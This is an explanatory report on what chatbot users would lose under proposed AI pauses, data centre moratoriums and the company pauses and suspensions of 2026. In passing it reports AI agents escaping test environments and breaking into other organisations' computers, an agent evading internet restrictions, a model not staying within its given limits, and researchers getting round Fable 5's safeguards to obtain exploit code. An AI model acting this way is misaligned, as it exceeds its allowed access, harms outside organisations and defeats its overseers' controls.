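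A ban on efficiency research, which PauseAI and MIRI propose in different forms, would prevent more of the decline in prices than either threshold. Companies could still adopt already published methods, and hosts could still undercut one another. If competition alone kept lowering prices at the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the $1 task would cost about 75 cents after two years, and prices would stop falling once profit margins were gone.

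| Source of price cuts | Ban above 10^26 | Ban above 10^24 | Ban on efficiency research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips | Continue | Continue | Stop, if the ban covers chip design |
| Serving software | Continues | Continues | Only known methods |
| Small models that match large ones | Mostly continue | Continue for simpler work | Only with known methods |
| Competition | Continues | Continues, with fewer new rivals | Continues until margins run out |

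These entries are inferences from how the models were made, since no government has tried any of the three rules.

### Which features needed a stronger model?

ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI began testing in February 2024, is mostly product engineering. The software saves notes about the user as text and adds them to the model's instructions in later conversations. The model's weights don't change, so a company could add the same feature to an existing model. Memory works better with a model that can handle a lot of text at once, which current models can already do.

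Some voice features depend on new models and others don't. In September 2023, ChatGPT used one program to turn speech into text, had the language model write a reply, and used another program to read it aloud. With GPT-4, this took an average of 5.4 seconds. In 2024 OpenAI trained GPT-4o to process and produce audio directly, which cut the average delay to about a third of a second and let the model respond to tone of voice. Better engineering could have shortened the old delay, but a model that received only text could not detect from someone's voice that they were upset.

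Search also began as a tool. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o for the version of search it released in October 2024, training it partly on answers from its reasoning model o1-preview. A pause on large training runs would have allowed that fine-tuning, but a ban on fine-tuning would have left users with the simpler tool.

Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, depend most on training. In spring 2023, programmers built Auto-GPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop so that it could set itself goals and use other programs. It often got stuck or repeated itself. A year later, the paper OSWorld introduced a test of ordinary computer tasks and reported that the best model completed 12 per cent of them, compared with 72 per cent for people. In January 2025, OpenAI reported 38 per cent on the same test for an agent it had made by training GPT-4o further with reinforcement learning. The surrounding software had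 also improved, so the gain wasn't all due to training.

| Feature | What OpenAI did | Pause on large training runs | Ban on fine-tuning too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Saved notes and added them to the instructions | Allowed | Allowed |
| Voice, 2023 | Put speech programs around a text model | Allowed | Allowed |
| Live voice, 2024 | Trained a new model on sound | Depends on the threshold | Prohibited |
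| Search, 2024 | Built a search tool and fine-tuned GPT-4o | Allowed | Basic version only |
| Computer-using agent, 2025 | Trained GPT-4o further | Allowed if further training is exempt | Prohibited |

The last two columns show what would have happened if the rule had been in force while OpenAI was developing each feature. A pause that began today would not remove any of these features. Companies could still make agents more useful through better tools, permissions and checks, but an agent that stops halfway through a long task may need a better model.

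### What the data centre moratorium would stop

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate six months before his superintelligence bill, which would freeze large models. From the day the act became law, the "construction or upgrading of new or existing" AI data centres could not "commence or proceed". The act does not mention a compute threshold or restrict training, releasing or running a model.

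"Proceed" means builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites. The bill covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or very high-powered server racks, whether or not anyone uses them for AI. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said a moratorium would "limit internet capacity, slow critical services", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The industry has an interest in saying so, but the bill's definition is wide enough to include some data centres that run other internet services.

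The text does not require any existing data centre to shut down. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could keep running on the chips already in place, and their developers could keep using those chips to train new models.

The bill doesn't define "upgrading". Its definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks, so replacing old chips with faster ones in an existing building would probably be illegal. Swapping a broken server for an identical one looks more like a repair, but if it counted as upgrading, capacity would shrink as equipment failed. Improving the software that serves the models should be allowed, since software isn't a building or a "stationary item".

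The sponsors describe the rule more narrowly. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, refers to the "expansion of existing data centers", which would leave room for replacing chips. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, describes a moratorium on building or upgrading "all new AI data center projects". But the House bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), has the same moratorium clause as the Senate bill, and courts would start from that clause.

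The chip clause would also limit capacity abroad. American officials would have to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, would qualify, because their laws would have to cover how AI products are approved, how jobs are protected and how the industry's wealth is shared. The export ban would also apply to equipment for existing foreign centres, with no exception for spare parts.

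The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions and expressly declared the moratorium over. The conditions include that new data centres don't raise consumers' electricity bills or worsen climate change. They also include federal approval of AI products before release, so ending the moratorium on new data centres would require a licensing system for new chatbots.

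The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". An Associated Press report published by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), said it was unlikely to advance in either chamber. At the end of August, LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) and *US HB9442* (2026) still listed the Senate and House bills in committee. Local moratoriums have had more success. In March, Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities that had them.

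### More users on the same chips

If demand grew while the number of chips stayed the same, users would probably notice tighter limits before higher prices, since that is how companies have handled shortages so far. In spring 2023, OpenAI limited paying users of GPT-4 to 25 messages every three hours. That November, it stopped accepting new ChatGPT Plus subscribers for about a month because demand exceeded its capacity. When its new image generator became popular in March 2025, OpenAI delayed it for free users and temporarily limited how many images people could make. Anthropic added weekly limits for Claude subscribers in August 2025, mainly to restrain a small number of very heavy users.

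No law caused these shortages, and companies ended or eased them partly by adding chips, which they could not do under the data centre moratorium.

ChatGPT grew from about 400 million weekly users in February 2025 to 800 million that October. At that rate, demand would grow 2.8-fold in a year. With the same chips and software, each person would get only about a third as much computation.

More efficient models could make up for all of this. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone cut the cost of a given answer 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed number of chips could handle that growth with a little to spare. This comparison is rough, because people want better answers and longer tasks as models improve, and the number of users cannot keep doubling. But it suggests that existing users would be worst off under a plan that limited both chips and efficiency research.

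Under the data centre moratorium alone, companies could still train new models, so training and serving would compete for the same chips. A company that feared falling behind its rivals might reserve chips for its next model and tighten usage limits on the current one.

### Could chips from training serve users?

A pause on training could have the opposite effect, because it would free chips that companies could use to answer users. The gain would depend on how much of its computing power a company already uses for this. Estimates based on press reports put OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2024 at about $7 billion, including around $2 billion for serving users, or inference. The later estimate cited by Transformer puts the share for inference at 44 per cent.

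If OpenAI moved all its chips to inference from that starting point, it could serve about 2.3 times as many requests. But a training threshold would not free all the other chips, because researchers use a large share of them for experiments, and most of those experiments could continue below the threshold.

Counting only a single large training run gives a lower estimate. By the estimate mentioned earlier, a run of 10^27 FLOP would use half of OpenAI's chips for three months, or an eighth of the company's capacity for a year. If OpenAI skipped one such run a year and used the chips for inference, its capacity to serve users would rise by about 28 per cent.

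So the gain might be between 28 and 127 per cent. If demand doubled every eight months, as it did in 2025, it would use up the smaller gain in about three months and the larger in about nine and a half. A pause on training would relieve a shortage for a while, and for longer if companies could still build data centres.

However, companies might not keep all those chips. They rent many of them, and a company that no longer needed them for training could let the contracts lapse instead of raising usage limits. It would have good reason to keep them if paying customers were waiting, but much less reason to keep them for free users.

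### Do free chatbots depend on future models?

Most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it. Many people suspect that investors cover the cost because they expect future models to be enormously profitable, so a long pause would end free access. OpenAI's finances give that idea some support. According to press reports, the company took in about $3.7 billion in 2024 and lost about $5 billion, which investors covered.

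In the same figures, however, OpenAI's spending on computing power for research and training that year roughly equalled its loss. If a pause had removed all of that spending and revenue had stayed the same, the company would have nearly broken even while still serving its free users. A real pause would remove only part of that spending, and some customers might leave if the product stopped improving.

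Serving each person is also fairly cheap on average. OpenAI spent $2 billion on inference in 2024, or about $10 for each of the roughly 200 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in the middle of that year. That average includes paying customers and other companies' use of OpenAI's models, so a typical free user probably cost less. Advertising could plausibly cover that cost. Meta earned almost $50 in 2024 for each person who used its apps daily, and OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT.

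Investors would still matter to a company that was losing money when a pause began. Some who had bought shares in the hope of much more powerful AI might refuse to provide more money, and the company would then have to cut costs quickly. Google would be under less pressure because its advertising business can pay for free access to Gemini.

All of this is inference from company finances. No study has tested what happens to free access when a developer stops training larger models. But free users seem more exposed than subscribers to a shortage of money or chips, because a company loses no subscription income when it gives free users a smaller model, fewer messages or more advertisements.

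## What have users lost in the pauses and withdrawals so far?

The pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 delayed new models, but they don't seem to have taken a chatbot away from anyone. People did lose service when Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023 under data-protection law, and when Anthropic suspended its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after a government order under export controls. Neither government was trying to pause training or enforce a compute threshold.

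Most of the company pauses came after AI agents escaped their restricted test environments and broke into other organisations' computers, or tried to.

| What stopped | Who decided | How long | What users could no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Italian regulator | About four weeks | Use ChatGPT from Italy |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | US government, then Anthropic | About 18 days | Use Fable 5; older Claude models still worked |
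| Some reinforcement learning at OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI | Two weeks | Nothing |
| Training of unreleased Claude models, summer 2026 | Anthropic | Several weeks | Nothing |
| Training and internal tool use at OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI | 11 days | Probably nothing |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | OpenAI | No end date announced with the decision | Nothing they already had |
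| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, from November 2026 | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Nothing yet |

### OpenAI's two pauses

In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it made its research environments more secure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It had also stopped some inference for work in which a model could run code or reach the internet, but only in its research clusters, which ChatGPT's customers don't use.

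The security work was expensive and delayed OpenAI's research. It may also have delayed GPT-6 Astra, which began to reach customers on 3 September. But most of the work came after the break-in at Hugging Face in July, so it is very unlikely to have delayed Astra by more than about seven weeks.

Some of the new precautions could affect users later. OpenAI uses automated systems to monitor its models when they use tools, which adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computation needed for the monitored work. In August this covered internal work. If the company monitored all its customers' requests this way, the same chips could handle about 17 per cent fewer of them.

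The September pause sounded more serious for customers. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI as saying it was pausing "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Read literally, that includes a subscriber asking Astra to search the web or analyse a spreadsheet.

OpenAI probably didn't mean customers. It later said it had resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The fault behind the pause was in a training environment, so switching off ChatGPT's tools would not have helped fix it. Paying customers would also have noticed at once if Astra had stopped searching the web.

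The pause is over. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its account of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. But the company decided not to resume training the model whose agent had evaded the internet restrictions. Customers had never used that model, so they lost at most a future product.

### Anthropic's pause and its six-week delay

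Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks that summer (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). People could still use the Claude models already on sale. The pause may have delayed a later model, but outsiders can't tell by how much without knowing when Anthropic had planned to release it.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a further delay of at least six weeks. The company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and he said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the decision.

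Users would notice nothing during those six weeks, because pretraining comes long before release, but they would get the next model later. Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay is small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. The company postponed only pretraining, so it could still improve its existing models through post-training.

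Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others, including leaders of its capabilities work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Some of them might otherwise have built features customers would have liked. But customers could also benefit from the safety work, particularly if they give an agent access to their files or email.

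Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, 11 days after the company joined the stock market. Share prices move for many reasons, and six weeks is far shorter than the pauses campaigners want, but there was no sign that a short delay would drive away investors whose money helps to pay for free chatbots.

### Releases held back

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to a list of incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Subscribers missed that upgrade but kept GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released another new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at about the same time.

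It is hard to say how much users missed, since the public never could compare the two Astra models. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. That could have harmed the customers themselves if, for example, an agent with access to someone's email sent a message it had only been asked to draft. So the older model may have been better for some users.

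The US government also slowed a release when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). By mid-July, GPT-5.6 Sol was already competing with Anthropic's models for subscribers, so ordinary customers seem to have waited only a few weeks.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using it, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a small number of trusted organisations could use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security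 concern.

The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users got the model back the next day.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. If so, customers lost access to Fable 5 in a suspension that did little to hinder attackers.

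Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the nonprofit research group Center for AI Safety, points out that Anthropic itself had judged Mythos 5 too risky for public release. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so if people could easily bypass its safeguards, the government had a reason to worry.

Most customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 45.7 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, compared with 53.3 per cent for Fable 5. Few people can have come to depend on that improvement in three days. No study seems to have measured how the suspension affected anyone's work.

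The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that software businesses had built with Fable 5 might stop working, even at firms whose staff were all American. Software that automatically switches to the newest model was at particular risk, according to the article.

The suspension also deprived subscribers of the last ten days of access to Fable 5 that Anthropic had included in its paid plans until 22 June, according to the technology site Noqta (2026). When the model returned, Anthropic gave most of them another seven days, with up to half of their weekly usage limit available for it. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026), people who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June could reportedly claim a partial refund, but only until 20 June. They would have had to decide without knowing when Fable 5 would return.

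Free users seem to have lost nothing, since Anthropic offered the model through paid plans and usage charges. In its statement, the company described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that sounds more like the audience for all its products than the number who had used this model in three days.

The model was slightly worse for programmers when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Opus 4.8 answered those requests instead, and users received a notice. Anthropic promised to reduce these false alarms but did not say how common they were.

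Pro subscribers lost Fable 5 for 18 days because of the government, and soon afterwards Anthropic made a business decision to drop it from their plan with no end date. From 20 July, the company included the model only in more expensive plans, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. Pro subscribers got a one-time credit of $100 and then had to pay for each use. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) links the company's earlier plan to remove the model from all subscriptions to a shortage of computing power.

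The order also shows that the American government could force a chatbot model off the market without a new AI law. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Obernolte introduced three weeks after Fable 5 returned, would limit such orders by requiring the commerce secretary to first determine that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, Fable 5 would not have come close to meeting that standard. But a provisional order under the bill could last 45 days, more than twice as long as the suspension in June.

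### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority announced that OpenAI had to stop processing the personal data of people in the country. It said the company had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. It also cited a recent leak that had exposed some subscribers' payment details. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

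The suspension of ChatGPT in Italy took more away from users than the Fable 5 suspension did. Free and paying users lost the whole product, including their saved conversations, and couldn't switch to an older ChatGPT model. OpenAI refunded Italians who had bought a subscription in March. It restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. It did not have to withdraw or retrain the model.

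In a 2023 paper, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where people share code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ChatGPT block, then recovered. Google searches and data from Tor, a network that hides a user's location, showed that Italians were also turning to tools to get round the block.

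The fall in output is less certain than that figure suggests. In a later paper covering more than 36,000 programmers, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced programmers got less done on routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been spending time on the chatbot's poor suggestions, whereas experts knew when to use it.

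The accounting researcher Jeremy Bertomeu and three colleagues found that during the block, shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI returned about 9 per cent less than shares in less exposed firms. This gap measures what investors feared, which may have included a longer block or other restrictions.

A similar block today would probably disrupt more work, because many more people use ChatGPT in their jobs now than when Italy blocked it, four months after its launch. It might also be harder to avoid. Italians could get round the block by making their computers appear to be in another country, but that would not work if OpenAI had to switch the service off everywhere.

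### Why a long legal pause could feel different

None of these cases resembles the pauses that campaigners and legislators propose. The company pauses whose length is known lasted weeks, while PauseAI wants a halt with no end date and MIRI's draft treaty could last for decades. Each company also paused alone and decided what to stop. Its rivals could continue, so customers who wanted a newer model could often get one elsewhere, which they couldn't do under a law that applied to every developer.

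Users also notice little during a short pause while a company still has finished models to release. In a pause of several years, the company would run out of models to release, and the ones already on sale would gradually go out of date.

OpenAI and Anthropic both kept selling their chatbots when they paused some training, so training and selling can be separated in practice as well as in the wording of a law. The Italian and Fable 5 cases provide little evidence about a pause on training, because in both the government restricted the use of an existing product. They are more useful for judging the emergency powers in some AI laws and bills. The Fable 5 case shows that an order aimed at some users can lead to all users losing a model.

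### How the companies' own plans treat current chatbots

Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. It said any slowdown would need worldwide coordination, because otherwise the least cautious developers could catch up. A letter in July called the idea "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei used the phrase in the title of an essay that September.

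In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for pacing AI development without stopping training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators working inside the companies would confirm it. Democratic governments and companies would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

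Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He calls today's models a "gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. His plan therefore depends on studying current models, and none of its three steps involves withdrawing them. Users would mainly wait longer for better ones. He suggests that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, though he says progress would still seem fast.

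The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is closer to a draft law. Amodei proposes five principles for frontier developers: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI improves itself, and a limit on the pace of the frontier as a whole. He still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

According to Diario TI's summary, the testing principle would let regulators block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable. That list does not mention chatbots already on sale. But the last principle would also let regulators block the "deployment" of models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, which could cover existing chatbots if deployment includes continued service. Amodei gives no values for those levels, so it is impossible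 to say whether Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra would already be above them.

The speed limit would affect users much less, delaying the next chatbot somewhat. A company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt. If the company finished a model on 1 March and regulators did not object, it could start selling the model that month, but its engineers could not use it to build a successor until the end of April or the end of May. With two such models a year and a 90-day wait for each, they could spend up to 180 days a year working with an older model.

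The same limit might have to apply to customers, since a rival could otherwise rent the model and use it for the work its maker had to postpone. Fable 5 already has a restriction of this kind. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic built in safeguards against helping to develop frontier models, and that a weaker model handles such requests. The company first planned to do this without telling users, but changed its mind after complaints. Most people would never run into such a rule, because they don't use chatbots to develop AI models.

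Two points that Amodei treats separately from the five principles could affect existing chatbots more. He wants states to be free to pass stricter safety rules, and companies to remain liable for harm their carelessness causes even if they have complied with the law. Both could apply to a model released years ago. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both but doubts that the required tests and audits would have any force.

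Other critics think the plan would change too little. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said nothing in it would stop progress from speeding up dramatically, according to Common Dreams (2026). Representative Casar responded by promoting his stricter alternative, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that regulators can't reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so official approval could help companies justify continuing. If they are right, users would keep getting new chatbots under the plan, but with less protection than official approval would lead them to expect.

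Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agreed with much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would support a law based on it. He said the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Under that standard, Anthropic could probably have kept Fable 5 on sale in June.
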